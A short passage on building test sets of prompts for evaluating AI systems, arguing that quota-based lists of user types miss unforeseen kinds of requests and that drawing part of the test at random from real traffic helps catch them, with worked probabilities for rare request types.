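The most serious objection to quotas is that a kind of request nobody has thought of won't get one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this point about lists of user types and scenarios, which can only be as varied as their designers' expectations. Synthetic prompts written to fill such a list have the same gaps.

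Evaluators with access to recent traffic can reduce this risk by reserving part of the test for requests drawn at random from unsorted traffic. If 200 of 1,000 prompts are drawn this way, a kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic has an 87% chance of appearing at least once. Someone who reads the sample can then give it a quota in the next round, and the 35% that Goldfarb and colleagues replace would leave room for it. For a kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic, the chance is 18%, so finding it depends much more on experts, user reports or luck.
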